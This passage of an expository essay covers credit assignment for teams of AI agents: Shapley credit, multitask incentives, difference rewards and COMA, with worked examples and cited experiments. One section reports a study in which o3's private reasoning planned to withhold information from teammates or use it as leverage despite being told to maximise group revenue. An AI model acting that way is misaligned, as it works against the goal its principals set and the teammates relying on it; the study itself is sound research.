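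Proposition 1 of the paper generalises the example by showing that nobody invests more than the efficient amount, whoever controls the assets. The main assumption is that a person's marginal return on investment is at least as high in a larger group with more assets as in a smaller one. The average in the Shapley formula therefore cannot exceed the marginal return in the full group, which a person is sure to receive only in the orders where they join last. Hart and Moore also assume that one person's investment never lowers the return on another's. When one person invests less, the others therefore have no reason to invest more to compensate, and everyone invests at or below the efficient level.

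Hart and Moore describe the assumption about larger groups as stronger than their others, and point out that some people may invest too much if it fails. An earlier model by Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart allows such overinvestment. When people would overinvest, weakening their incentives can help, for example by dividing the ownership of assets that are useful only together. The substitutes row of the table, where agents work at 4.8 instead of 4, is a small example of overinvestment.

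They also consider what happens when people choose which skill to learn as well as how much to invest. Because part of the reward depends on what a person adds to smaller groups, the person may prefer a skill that is useful in those groups to one that is best for the full group. Suppose a coding agent can write code that fits its partner's plan, which is worth 10 with the plan and nothing without it, or code that ignores the plan, which is worth 8 either way. Both take the same effort, and the plan has no value of its own. Shapley credit gives the coder 5 for the first kind of code and 8 for the second, so the coder ignores the plan and the team gets 8 instead of 10.

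Shapley credit can cause this distortion even when effort is free, whereas a fixed share does no harm in that case. *A Free and Fair Economy* (Demeze-Jouatsa, Pongou and Tondji, 2021) gives an example without costs in which agent 1 has an action that would produce 13 if agent 2 did nothing, and agent 2 has one that would produce 12 if agent 1 did nothing. Together the two actions produce only 2. Agent 1's credit is then 1.5, the average of 13, its contribution if it joins first, and −10, its contribution if it joins second. Agent 2 receives 0.5. Neither agent could get more by changing its action alone, and this is the only equilibrium in which the agents don't randomise, although other choices would produce 13. With an equal split, every such equilibrium would produce 12 or 13.

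### Why Holmström's theorem does not settle the matter

Shapley credit is budget-balanced, and with independent efforts it leads to efficient effort. This doesn't contradict Holmström's theorem, which covers only payments based on team value alone, because Shapley credit also depends on what each agent did. With b = 0, efforts of 6 and 6 produce 72, and so do efforts of 8 and 4. A rule based on team value alone has to pay agent 1 the same in both cases, while Shapley credit pays it 36 in the first and 48 in the second.

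With Shapley credit and independent efforts, the rule no longer has to penalise everyone for one agent's shortfall. If an agent causes a loss of ε, only that agent's credit falls, and it falls by ε. Total credit therefore falls by the same amount as the joint result, so the budget still balances.

The losses in the other two rows of the table therefore have a different cause. The formula compares each agent's work with what would happen if some of its teammates made no effort, and changing that baseline can remove the problem. Demeze-Jouatsa and colleagues allow any set of reference actions to replace zero effort as the baseline. Each agent receives an equal share of what the reference actions produce, and the Shapley formula divides any gain or loss relative to that output. They prove that if the reference actions maximise output, choosing them is an equilibrium, because an agent that is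 the only one to deviate bears the whole change in output.

The same argument works when effort has a private cost, provided that the reference actions are the efficient efforts. In the example with b = 0.5, let the default effort be 12 instead of 0. Each agent then starts with half of 216, and agent 1's credit is

108 + (9 + 0.25·e2)(e1 − 12)

Agent 1's credit minus its cost is highest at e1 = 9 + 0.25·e2. Agent 2 faces the same condition with the roles reversed, so both choose 12. The team gets the full surplus of 72, and the credits still sum to V.

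To use this scheme, the designer has to know the efficient efforts in advance and estimate what the team would have produced with them. The scheme also requires fines, because an agent that does nothing while its partner works at 12 receives 108 − 144 = −36. With a default of zero effort, the designer does not need to know the efficient efforts, which may justify a moderate loss of surplus.

### Fairness and guaranteed equilibria

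Shapley credit has other advantages for a designer. Agents that contribute equally receive equal credit, and an agent that adds nothing to any group receives nothing, whereas an equal split would pay it the same as everyone else. Demeze-Jouatsa and colleagues show that the Shapley value is still the only rule that satisfies basic principles of this kind when agents choose their own inputs. The credits also balance the budget, so the designer can pay them without outside funds.

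Shapley credit also helps when agents choose which task to work on. Suppose two agents can each join either of two identical tasks. On either one, agent A alone produces 10, agent B alone produces 2, and both together produce 10. If the agents on a task split its value equally, B gains by joining A, because 5 is more than 2. A then gains by moving to the other task, because 10 is more than 5, and B follows again, so no pair of choices is stable. With Shapley credit, A would receive 9 and B 1 on a shared task. Each receives more by working alone, so they stay on separate tasks and produce the maximum total of 12.

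Gopalakrishnan, Marden and Wierman (2014), in *Potential Games are Necessary to Ensure Pure Nash Equilibria*, studied welfare-sharing games, in which each agent picks one or more tasks, the value of a task depends on who picked it, and a rule divides that value among those agents. They proved that only the Shapley value and its weighted versions can balance the budget and guarantee a Nash equilibrium without randomised choices, whatever tasks are open to each agent. The weighted versions can divide joint terms unequally or give some agents priority over others. Earlier work had shown this result for one especially awkward way in which value might depend on the agents, and Gopalakrishnan and colleagues extended it to every way.

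The guarantee rests on a single function, called a potential. Under the unweighted Shapley value, whenever one agent changes its choice, the potential changes by exactly as much as that agent's reward. As with a shared reward, agents with finitely many options that make one improving change at a time must therefore reach an equilibrium. In the two-agent example, the potential is

6(e1 + e2) + b·e1·e2/2 − e1²/2 − e2²/2

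This is the surplus with the interaction term cut in half. The agents end up choosing the efforts that would maximise the team's surplus if their efforts affected each other half as strongly.

The guarantee still holds when agents have private costs, as the formula shows. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues note that their model extends to agents that place their own values on actions, and Demeze-Jouatsa and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists for workers who bear the cost of their effort.

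### Limits of the guarantees

Even when an equilibrium exists, it can produce far less than the maximum. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues report that, for some value functions, there are games in which even the best equilibrium produces only half of the maximum, whatever weights are chosen. *Dynamics of Profit-Sharing Games* (Augustine, Chen and colleagues, 2010) studies agents that choose teams and add less to a larger team than to a smaller one. In that setting, every equilibrium under Shapley credit produces at least half of the maximum.

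A team can lose nearly half of its potential output when agents crowd into the same task. Suppose ten agents can each choose between an easy task, which is worth 1 and needs only one agent, and nine other tasks worth 0.09 each. If all ten choose the easy task, each receives 0.1 and none would gain by switching. The team produces 1, although it could produce 1.81 if nine agents each took a different one of the other tasks. *Incentives and Efficiency in Uncertain Collaborative Environments* (2013) finds that agents who divide their effort among projects can cause similar losses by crowding into an easy project of low value instead of trying a hard one of high value. It also proves that the team achieves at least half of the best possible total under rules that give each agent at least its marginal contribution, as Shapley credit does when efforts are substitutes.

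These bounds apply to agents that decide where to work. Changing teams costs nothing in Augustine and colleagues' model, and each agent has a fixed amount of effort in the model with projects. When agents also decide how much to work and bear the cost themselves, Shapley credit can waste almost the whole surplus. If each search in the bug example cost 0.33 instead of 0.3, all three agents would still search, because each would receive slightly more than 0.33. The surplus would be 0.002, compared with 0.47 if only one agent searched.

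There may also be several equilibria, and the guarantee doesn't determine which one the agents reach. Demeze-Jouatsa and colleagues give an example with two workers, Bettina and Diana, who choose among four levels of effort. In one equilibrium, both work and the total left after costs is 6. In the other, Bettina does nothing and Diana works hard enough to bring the total to 8, the most that any choice of efforts can achieve. An idle agent therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the incentives have failed.

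Shapley credits may be hard to compute. A team of ten agents contains 1,024 possible groups, counting the empty one, and a team of twenty contains more than a million. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues point out that the calculation can require exponentially many marginal contributions, although the structure of some value functions allows shortcuts. For AI agents, valuing one group may mean rerunning the whole task without the other agents, so a designer who trains language models on Shapley credit will usually have to estimate it. The analysis here also assumes that agents receive the credits themselves, not shares of a fixed prize, and that no agent can pose as several.

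## Help that individual measures miss

To assign Shapley credit, a designer has to know what each agent adds to every possible group of agents. Simpler schemes reward each agent for output that can be traced to it, such as the tests its code passes. But some of the most useful work in a team raises other agents' output, such as checking their code, passing on facts, keeping a shared folder in order or leaving notes for whoever takes the next step. If the scheme rewards only traced output, an agent's marginal share of the value of this help is zero, even if its marginal share of its own output is one.

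### Dividing effort between output and help

Suppose an agent has 10 units of effort. It spends m units on its own task and the remaining h = 10 − m on helping teammates. Its own output is worth X = 10√m, and its help adds Y = 20√h to what the others produce. The part of team value that depends on this agent is V = X + Y. The agent loses nothing by helping except the reward it would have earned by spending that effort on its own task.

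The best split for the team is the one where the last unit of effort adds the same value in either use:

5/√m = 10/√h

This gives m = 2 and h = 8. Now suppose that the designer can trace X to the agent but not Y, and pays w·X + (1 − w)·V, where w is the weight on the individual measure. Because V already contains X, this reward equals X + (1 − w)·Y. The agent therefore counts only a fraction 1 − w of the value of its help, and chooses h = 4(1 − w)²·m:

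| Weight w on own output | Effort on own task | Effort on help | Own output X | Team value V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 8 | 14.1 | 70.7 |
| 0.25 | 3.1 | 6.9 | 17.5 | 70.2 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 22.4 | 67.1 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 | 28.3 | 56.6 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 31.6 | 31.6 |

As w rises from 0 to 1, the agent's measured output more than doubles and team value falls by more than half. The agent uses all 10 units in every row, so it is not a lazy agent. A small weight on the individual measure does little harm, and most of the loss comes at high values of w.

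Fixed shares make the problem worse when they are combined with a measure of individual output. In a team of four, if the designer gives equal weight to V/4 and to the agent's whole own output, the agent spends only 1.4 units on help, compared with 5 when the whole of V replaces V/4. Rewarding each agent with V/4 alone would still produce the best split.

### The multitask argument

Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, developed the general argument about employees who divide their attention among several tasks. If the tasks compete for the same time, more effort on one makes additional effort on the others harder. Stronger pay for a measured task therefore draws effort away from an unmeasured one, even if the employer doesn't change the pay for the unmeasured task. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores may neglect curiosity and creative thinking, and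 workers on piece rates may neglect the machines they share.

When the employer can measure the first task exactly and the second not at all, the best pay rate for the first is

α = B1 − B2 · (C12/C22)

Here B1 and B2 are the values of one more unit of effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. The ratio C12/C22, taken from the second derivatives of the employee's cost function, is the amount of unmeasured effort that each extra unit of measured effort displaces. If a unit of measured work adds 10 and displaces half a unit of help worth 20 per unit, the best rate is zero. The formula assumes that the employee does some of the unmeasured work without pay.

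Holmström and Milgrom also describe a builder who renovates a home. The homeowner can easily check whether the builder finishes on time, but not how much care the builder takes, and without care the job is worthless. The builder is content to work a certain number of hours and doesn't mind how they are split between speed and care. For a fixed fee, the builder splits them as the homeowner asks, but if there is any bonus for speed, the builder puts all the effort into speed. A fixed fee is therefore best, even if the builder is indifferent to risk, like an agent trained to maximise average reward.

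An agent trained by reinforcement learning would learn nothing from a fixed reward, because the training depends on differences in reward. The closest equivalent to the builder's unpaid care is the willingness to help that a language model has from earlier training. Further training that rewards the model for its own output could weaken that willingness. Holmström and Milgrom warn of this danger in jobs that combine individual projects with teamwork. If the employer can't assess contributions to the teamwork, they argue, rewarding the projects will draw attention away from it.

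One of their remedies is for the employer to put the easily measured tasks in one job with strong incentives and the rest in another with weak ones. A designer can do the same by creating a reviewer agent with no output of its own to favour. The reviewer still needs a reason to review well, such as a share of team value.

### When it pays to induce help

An employer can also give an agent a reason to help another by paying it for the other's results. *Incentives to Help in Multi-Agent Situations* (Itoh, 1991) models agents who each choose their own effort and how much help to give. In this model, the employer does best with either a clear division of labour or substantial teamwork.

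A simpler model in Itoh's *Cooperation in Hierarchical Organizations* (1991) shows what this depends on. Two agents, A and B, each start with one task. If the employer makes A's pay depend partly on B's task, luck in that task also affects A's pay, and the employer has to compensate A for the risk. B may also work less because A is helping.

If the first bit of help is almost no burden to A and takes no effort away from A's own task, a small stake in B's result is enough to get A to help a little. B cuts back its own effort, but the employer can then induce B's remaining effort for less pay, and the saving outweighs the loss. If luck affects the two tasks independently and effort has diminishing returns, the employer does best to make both agents responsible for both tasks.

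The result can change if helping takes time from A's own work, as in Holmström and Milgrom's model. A then needs a sizeable stake in the teammate's result to give even a little help, and the employer has to pay A for the risk that comes with that stake. Among AI agents, reviewing a long program can take a lot of time from an agent's own work, while passing on a fact it has already found takes little. A trained agent needs no compensation for risk, but luck in a teammate's result still makes its reward noisier.

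Help also conflicts with ranking agents against each other. If the same luck affects both agents, for example because both tasks turn out to be hard, an employer can filter it out by paying each agent for doing better than the other. But then neither gains by helping, and each gains by damaging the other's work. When one task is much harder to provide incentives for than the other, Itoh finds that inducing help is better if the correlation between the agents' luck is below a threshold, and comparison is better above it, even allowing for sabotage. If the employer can prevent sabotage by keeping the agents apart, the threshold is lower.

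### Local and global rewards for routers

In *Reward Design in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Packet Routing*, Mao, Gong and Xiao (2020) tested how much of a network each agent's reward should cover. The agents are routers that split traffic among several paths, and their shared goal is to minimize the load on the busiest link, as a fraction of its capacity. A router can relieve a distant link without improving any of its own, so a reward based only on its own links gives it no credit for this help.

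They compared seven rewards:

- The global reward is 1 minus the load on the busiest link in the whole network.
- The direct local reward uses the same formula but counts only the links attached to the router.
- The basin local reward counts every link that the router's traffic can reach.
- Two mixed rewards add the global reward to one of the local rewards.
- Two adaptive rewards do the same, but gradually reduce the weight on the local part during training.

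Mao and colleagues ran each reward ten times on three networks. Each cell gives the percentage of runs that converged, followed by the average load on the busiest link:

| Reward | Simple network | Moderate network | Complex network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | 30%, 0.77 | 30%, 0.73 | 10%, 0.80 |
| Direct local | 50%, 0.80 | 40%, 0.73 | 30%, 0.75 |
| Basin local | 50%, 0.74 | 50%, 0.62 | 20%, 0.70 |
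| Mixed, direct | 60%, 0.77 | 50%, 0.64 | 50%, 0.72 |
| Mixed, basin | 80%, 0.75 | 90%, 0.68 | 30%, 0.73 |
| Adaptive, direct | 70%, 0.70 | 70%, 0.67 | 60%, 0.73 |
| Adaptive, basin | 90%, 0.73 | 90%, 0.73 | 50%, 0.65 |

The direct local reward failed as the multitask argument predicts. In most of the failed runs on the simple network, the most or least loaded link was one of two beyond the learning routers' own. The basin reward covers those links and led to a lower peak load than the direct reward on all three networks.

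But the global reward, which covers everything, converged least often. In the worked example, a weight of zero on the agent's own output is best because the agent knows what its help achieves. A router has to learn this, which is hard to do from a team reward, and adding a local term helps. The adaptive rewards rely on the local term early on and then move towards the true goal. They converged most often or tied for it on every network, though Mao and colleagues found them sensitive to training settings. They call their experiments preliminary, and with ten runs per reward, a gap of 10 percentage points amounts to a single run.

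### Do language models help when nothing rewards it?

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) describes a game in which agents lose nothing by helping each other. Ten copies of one language model play for 20 rounds. Each copy always has two tasks, and each task requires four pieces of information that other agents may hold. An agent that sends a piece keeps its own copy. Agents earn $10,000 for every task they submit and nothing for answering requests, but the instructions tell them all to maximise the group's total revenue. A simple program that always asks, answers and submits completes 204 tasks.

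In a second condition, Yadav and colleagues paid the sender $1,000 for each piece it shared:

| Model | Tasks completed, % of 204 | Requests answered | Change in tasks with sharing bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 79% | 108% | +1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 88% | −5% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 95% | +20% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 52% | +47% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 45% | +75% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 30% | 66% | +10% |
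| o3 | 17% | 60% | +191% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 77% | +20% |

Gemini-2.5-Pro exceeds 100% because it also sent information nobody had requested. The three models that answered the smallest share of requests gained most from the bonus, and o3 went from 34 tasks to about 100. In o3's private reasoning, 39% of entries contained explicit plans to withhold information or use it as leverage. Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 had no such entries.

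To separate unwillingness from incompetence, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. When the system answered every request, o3 reached 95% of the maximum. When the system made all the requests and o3 answered them, it reached 15%. This fits with deliberate withholding, but the second condition is hard to interpret for any model because the number of automatic requests may have caused problems of its own. Automatic requests cut o3-mini's result from 50% to 17%, although it had answered 95% of requests in the original game.

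The agents' own payoffs gave them no reason either to share or to withhold, so a small bonus was enough to make sharing the better choice. If helping lowered an agent's own payoff, the bonus would have to exceed that loss. The eight models, all from 2025, were also only told about their payoffs in a prompt, not trained on them.

Newer models vary just as widely. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models in small teams where a scripted teammate creates a problem. Each model was scored only on tasks it could solve alone. In the tests of initiative, the team needs something that is nobody's job, such as help for a struggling colleague, and nobody asks the model to act. Five leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic passed 73% of these tests, compared with 16% for seven open-weight models. On sharing and seeking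 information, the figures were 88% and 30%. The study did not vary the reward, so its results measure how much unrewarded help a designer can expect before further training.

Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained a model to work in teams of up to nine agents that all learn from one team reward, with no estimate of who contributed what. The share of team runs in which an agent planned or offered to help a teammate rose from 10% early in training to close to 60% by the end. The share of runs with at least one peer review rose from 40% to 67%. The time limit also rose, from two hours to just over five, which left more time for reviews. But longer runs don't explain the whole increase, because the number of tokens agents used per hour to write and read reviews also tripled.

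Without a comparison group trained on individual rewards, these figures don't show that the team reward caused the change. The model also didn't end up more generous when payoffs were individual. In a separate game where agents chose how much of their own money to put into a common pool, average contributions rose from 49% early in training to a peak of 81%, then fell to 31% and ended at about half. When agents could punish each other, contributions stayed at 94% or more throughout.

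### How far better attribution helps

An obvious remedy is to trace help better and reward it. In the worked example, suppose the designer can trace a fraction q of the value of the agent's help and rewards the agent with X + qY. This gives the same incentives as a weight of w = 1 − q, so the table also shows the effect of tracing. Tracing a quarter of the value raises V from 31.6 to 56.6, and tracing half raises it to 67.1. Tracing all of it instead of three quarters adds only 0.5. With full tracing, the agent receives its whole marginal contribution, which is also the aim of difference rewards.

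Help is harder to trace when its effects are spread over many agents. Suppose an agent's work on its own task raises its chance of success from 50% to 68%, while a note to nine teammates raises each one's chance from 50% to 52%. Both add 0.18 successes on average. A designer could estimate each effect by running the task repeatedly with and without the work or the note. If all outcomes are independent, reducing the standard error to half the effect takes about 58 pairs of runs for the agent's own work and about 555 for the note, because nine agents' outcomes vary randomly instead of one's. Using the same random draws in both runs of a pair would reduce this noise where the system allows it. A judge model that reads the transcript could avoid the reruns but would add its own errors.

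In human firms, a noisy measure of help can also weaken the incentive for an employee's other work. Holmström explains that when two tasks compete directly for an employee's time and both are essential, the employer must pay the same rate for both. If one task is measured poorly, tying pay strongly to that measure is risky for the employee, so the employer has to lower both rates. The designer of a trained agent can keep both rates high if the measure is right on average, but the noise means the agent needs more training runs.

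More runs don't correct a measure that consistently misses some kinds of help. If the designer can trace review comments but not the upkeep of a shared folder, rewarding comments draws effort away from the folder, just as rewarding output draws effort away from help in general. Some help is also useful only after the training episode has ended, for example when clear documentation saves another team time a week later. The designer can't credit this help through tracing without extending the episode or including an estimate of the help's later value in V.

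## Difference rewards: paying the full marginal contribution

Difference rewards credit an agent for help that individual measures miss. The reward is the team's value minus the value the team would have had if the agent had taken its default action. Help that raises a teammate's output increases the first value but not the second, so it increases the helper's reward.

Write ei for agent i's effort, e−i for everyone else's, and di for the default. The difference reward is

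Di = V(ei, e−i) − V(di, e−i)

The second term does not contain ei. If the agent changes its effort to ei′ while the others carry on as before, that term cancels:

Di(ei′) − Di(ei) = V(ei′, e−i) − V(ei, e−i)

When an agent changes its action, its difference reward changes by exactly as much as team value, so its marginal share is one. Its reward minus its private cost then changes by exactly as much as the team's surplus, provided that its action doesn't change the other agents' costs. *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* points out that the same argument works when the reward is team value minus any quantity that doesn't depend on the agent's own action. The team reward is the case where that quantity is zero.

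### Effort and payments in the two-agent example

Let the default be no effort. Agent 1's difference reward is then

D1 = 6e1 + b·e1·e2

Shapley credit gives the agent half of the joint term b·e1·e2, and the difference reward gives it all of that term. Agent 1 stops adding effort where e1 = 6 + b·e2, which is the condition for efficiency, and agent 2 does the same. Both therefore choose the efficient effort in all three cases:

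| Efforts | b | Effort, each agent | Difference reward, each agent | Sum of difference rewards | Team value V | Sum of team rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complements | 0.5 | 12 | 144 | 288 | 216 | 432 |
| Independent | 0 | 6 | 36 | 72 | 72 | 144 |
| Substitutes | −0.5 | 4 | 16 | 32 | 40 | 80 |

Each agent gets credit for the whole joint term, so the sum of their rewards counts it twice. With complements, the joint term is 72, so the rewards add up to 72 more than the team value. With substitutes, the joint term is −8, so they add up to 8 less.

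Difference rewards also correct the two larger failures of Shapley credit. In the bug search, a second agent would receive only the 0.16 that its search adds, less than the 0.3 it would spend searching, so only one agent searches. In a pipeline that produces nothing unless everyone contributes, each agent's difference reward is all of V. Ten agents can then sustain the efficient effort of 6 each, compared with 0.6 under Shapley credit, but their rewards add up to ten times V.

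### When the total matters

The rewards used to train AI agents don't have to come out of anyone's budget. *Incentives in Teams* (Groves, 1973) points out that if employees' compensation is only a "success indicator" and not money, it need not add up to any fixed fraction of what the organisation earns. Wolpert and Tumer add that a designer who writes the agents' goals doesn't need the auctions and similar devices that economists use to get people to reveal what they want.

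If the reward is money or computing time, the designer of the team with complements has to hand out 288 for a result worth 216. Scaling every reward down to three quarters would cut the marginal share to 0.75. Each agent would then choose an effort of 7.2, less than the 8 it chooses under Shapley credit. A fixed charge of 36 per agent would cover the gap without affecting effort, but the designer has to predict what the agents will do in order to set it.

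Groves's own scheme includes such a charge. He considers a company whose units affect each other only through the head office, which divides a scarce resource among them according to their managers' reports. A manager who cares only about the unit's own profit may gain by misreporting. Groves therefore takes each unit's profit, adds the profit that the head office expects the other units to make given all the reports, and subtracts a constant, which he likens to the price of a franchise. The manager's payoff is then the expected profit of the whole company minus that constant. If the other managers report truthfully and decide well, each manager does best by doing the same.

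A difference reward calculated from V alone leaves out any private costs that an agent imposes on its teammates. Suppose an agent sends a long message to nine teammates, who each spend tokens reading it. If those tokens don't enter V, the sender's reward doesn't fall, so it will send too many messages. Groves's scheme avoids this problem because it counts the other units' profits after costs. A designer can do the same by calculating the difference reward from team value minus the other agents' costs.

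### Why the team reward is harder to learn from

*When Smoothness is Not Enough* (Chandan, Paccagnan and Marden, 2019) points out that the team reward and the difference reward have the same Nash equilibria, because when an agent switches from one action to another, both rewards change by the same amount. A difference reward therefore has no incentive advantage over a team reward for agents that know exactly what their actions do. However, it costs less, as the table shows, and is easier to learn from.

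Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, formally define a factored system. A system is factored if, whenever two situations differ only in what one agent does, that agent's reward ranks them in the same order as team value does. They contrast this with the condition that any change that raises every agent's reward must also raise team value. All budget-balanced schemes satisfy that condition, since the rewards sum to team value, but they show that agents can still drive team value down under it.

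Their measure of learnability divides a reward's sensitivity to the agent's own action by its sensitivity to everyone else's. In the two-agent example with b = 0.5 and efforts of 12, one more unit of agent 1's effort raises agent 1's team reward and difference reward by 12 each. One more unit of agent 2's effort raises agent 1's team reward by 12 but its difference reward by only 6. Learnability is therefore 1 for the team reward and 2 for the difference reward.

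The gap widens in larger teams. Suppose 100 agents make independent contributions, each with a standard deviation of one unit. The other 99 agents add noise with a standard deviation of about 10 units to each agent's team reward, but none to its difference reward.

A team reward may also require more communication. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) notes that every router in a large network would need to know the throughput of the entire network at every step.

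### The bar problem

Wolpert and colleagues call their difference reward the "wonderful life" utility, after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what his town would have been like without him. They tested it on a version of economist Brian Arthur's El Farol bar problem. Each week, 168 agents pick one of seven nights to go to a bar. A night with x visitors is worth x·exp(−x/6), which is highest at six visitors, or 42 over the week, so there are four times as many agents as the bar can comfortably hold. Each agent estimates the reward for each night, tends to pick nights with high estimates, and explores less over time.

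The experiment compared three rewards:

- The team reward is the total value of all seven nights.
- The second reward divides each night's value equally among its visitors. This is also their Shapley credit, because visitors on the same night are interchangeable.
- The difference reward is the total value minus what it would have been if the agent had stayed at home.

The best arrangement puts six agents on each of six nights and the other 132 on the seventh, for a total value of about 13.2. This arrangement is unstable under Shapley credit, because an agent on the crowded night receives almost nothing and would receive 0.31 by moving to a night with six visitors. Its arrival would lower that night's value from 2.21 to 2.18. Under difference rewards, the agent would therefore receive −0.03 for the same move, so it stays on the crowded night.

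In a typical run, agents with the difference reward had found the best arrangement by week 2,000, with an average value of 13.05. The team reward gave 6.01 at that point, and Shapley credit gave 3.25 because the agents had spread themselves evenly over the week. Over 50 runs, the team reward also reached the optimum, but it took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as the difference reward. In an easier version where only one night had any value, it took 1,250 weeks, five times as long as the difference reward. The team reward worked well with few agents and worse as their number grew, while the number of agents made little difference to the wonderful life utility.

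In *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2014), Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues found the same ranking in a similar problem with 100 agents on a crowded beach. Agents rewarded for the value of their own section did worst, those given a team reward did better, and those given a difference reward did better still.

The difference reward did less well in a second task, where four agents explored a grid to observe four points of interest and only the best observation of each point counted towards team value. A local reward gave each agent credit for all its own observations, even if a teammate had a better view. This local reward matched the difference reward on a 10 × 10 grid and clearly beat it on a 100 × 100 grid where some moves failed. Agents in this task rarely get in each other's way, so selfish behaviour does little harm. The difference reward is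 zero unless an agent has a better view of some point than all its teammates, so it gives agents little guidance.

Devlin and colleagues note that difference rewards work best when the team's reward changes gradually everywhere. They added a bonus for moving away from the centre, in a form that leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged. With this bonus, performance under the difference reward rose by 196% and exceeded performance under the local reward.

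### Choosing the default

The choice of default doesn't affect incentives, because the default appears only in the subtracted term. It does affect noise and the size of the payments. In the two-agent example, suppose the default is an effort of 12 instead of 0. Agent 1's reward becomes

D1 = (6 + 0.5·e2)(e1 − 12)

When agent 1 works at 12, changes in agent 2's effort no longer affect this reward. But the reward is then zero, while agent 1's effort costs it 72. This doesn't matter in training, but an agent that was free to leave would do so.

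The example reflects a general result from Wolpert and Tumer's *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*. Under mild approximations, the least noisy difference reward subtracts the average team value over the agent's possible actions, weighted by how often the agent takes each one. They call this the "aristocrat" utility. It is circular because the average depends on how the agent behaves, and the new reward changes that behavior. They work around this by using a fixed default close to the agent's average action.

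They tested this in another set of bar problems, in which each agent picked between one and six nights a week. The three defaults were staying at home, attending every night, and attending a fraction of every night, equal to the number of nights picked divided by seven. These defaults existed only in the calculation, and the agents could not choose them. The fractional default did best overall and quickly reached the optimum when each agent picked one night. Staying at home also did well. Attending every night did badly when agents picked few nights, but caught up when they picked six, since the default was then close to what they did.

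Difference rewards need more care in tasks with several steps, because an agent's action can change what its teammates do later. Suppose a planner writes a plan and a coder follows it. If the designer calculates the subtracted term by deleting the plan but keeping the finished code, the tests still pass and the planner appears to have added nothing. The subtracted term now depends on the planner's action, because the plan shaped the code.

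Wolpert and colleagues handle this by resetting everything that the agent's action influenced. In this example, that means deleting the code as well, which makes the planner's reward equal to the team reward. The designer could instead rerun the coder without a plan. The resulting reward is also aligned and better measures what the plan added, but it requires an extra run.

### Learning the counterfactual

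Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, developed a method, COMA, that needs neither a hand-picked default nor extra simulations. It trains a critic, a network that estimates the team's future reward Q(s, u) from the state s and the joint action u. If agent i takes action ui while the others take u−i, its learning signal is

Ai = Q(s, u) − Σ πi(u′)·Q(s, (u′, u−i))

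The sum runs over every action u′ the agent could have taken, and πi(u′) is the probability that it takes that action. This has the same form as the aristocrat utility, but the circularity does no harm here. A policy-gradient method multiplies the learning signal by the gradient of log πi. For any baseline B that is the same for all of the agent's actions, the average contribution to the update is

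Σ πi(u)·∇log πi(u)·B = B·∇Σ πi(u) = B·∇1 = 0

COMA therefore pushes each agent in the same average direction as the team reward, with less noise. It addresses only the statistical problem. If a designer gave each agent half of V as its reward and subtracted all of its effort, adding a COMA baseline would help the agents learn to do too little.

The critic takes the other agents' actions as input and outputs one estimate for each action available to the agent being evaluated. For five agents with ten actions each, it needs 10 outputs instead of the 100,000 needed to cover every joint action. Foerster and colleagues tested COMA in StarCraft battles, where a separate agent with a limited view controlled each unit. On average, COMA performed significantly better than other multi-agent actor-critic methods, and its best agents were competitive with central controllers that had access to information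 about the whole battlefield.

Later researchers kept the basic idea. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes COMA as a difference reward that comes from a learned critic instead of a model of the environment. *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still treats COMA as the standard example of a widely used family of methods. That paper's method, LEICA, also averages over the agent's possible actions, but it averages over the teammates' behaviour as well, while COMA holds their actual actions fixed. Leave-one-out credit for language models, which compares a team's result with and without one member, belongs to the same family.

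Calculating a difference reward directly takes one counterfactual per agent, so a team of ten needs ten extra evaluations, compared with up to 1,024 groups for exact Shapley credit. If the designer measures V directly, misjudging what the team would have done without the agent changes the reward but not the agent's incentives, as long as the error doesn't depend on the agent's action. In COMA, however, a critic estimates both terms of the difference, so if it overrates one of the agent's actions, the agent learns to take that action more often.

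### Tasks that need two agents at once

The alignment proof changes one agent's action and holds the others fixed. In the earlier example, the program is worth 1 if both agents run their checks and 0 otherwise, and each agent loses 0.3 by running its check. If neither agent is checking, an agent that starts checking alone adds nothing to team value, so its difference reward is 0 and it loses 0.3. It is therefore an equilibrium for neither agent to check, as it is under the team reward. A different default would not help, because the default does not affect what an agent gains by switching actions.

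Full marginal credit does make this trap easier to escape. If the partner checks with probability p, checking raises an agent's expected difference reward by p, so checking is worthwhile once p exceeds 0.3. If each agent instead received half of the value, p would have to exceed 0.6. But under either reward, agents that start out checking only 5% of the time will learn to stop.

In *A Replicator Dynamics Analysis of Difference Evaluation Functions*, Colby and Tumer (2015) show that difference rewards help with such tasks when the best action currently has a below-average payoff, for example because the partner rarely does its part. In their two-agent model, each action's probability grows or shrinks in proportion to its payoff relative to the average. They prove that, under this condition, the best action's probability in the next round is higher with difference rewards than with the team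 reward.

This result is weaker than it may sound, because their version of the difference reward adds the same positive amount to the payoff of every action, which slows all changes. Suppose the best action has a payoff of 1 and the average payoff is 2. With the team reward, the best action's probability halves in the next round. If the difference reward adds 3 to both payoffs, they become 4 and 5, and the probability falls by only a fifth. The best action still becomes less likely, but the partner has more time to start contributing.

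### Worst-case comparisons with other rewards

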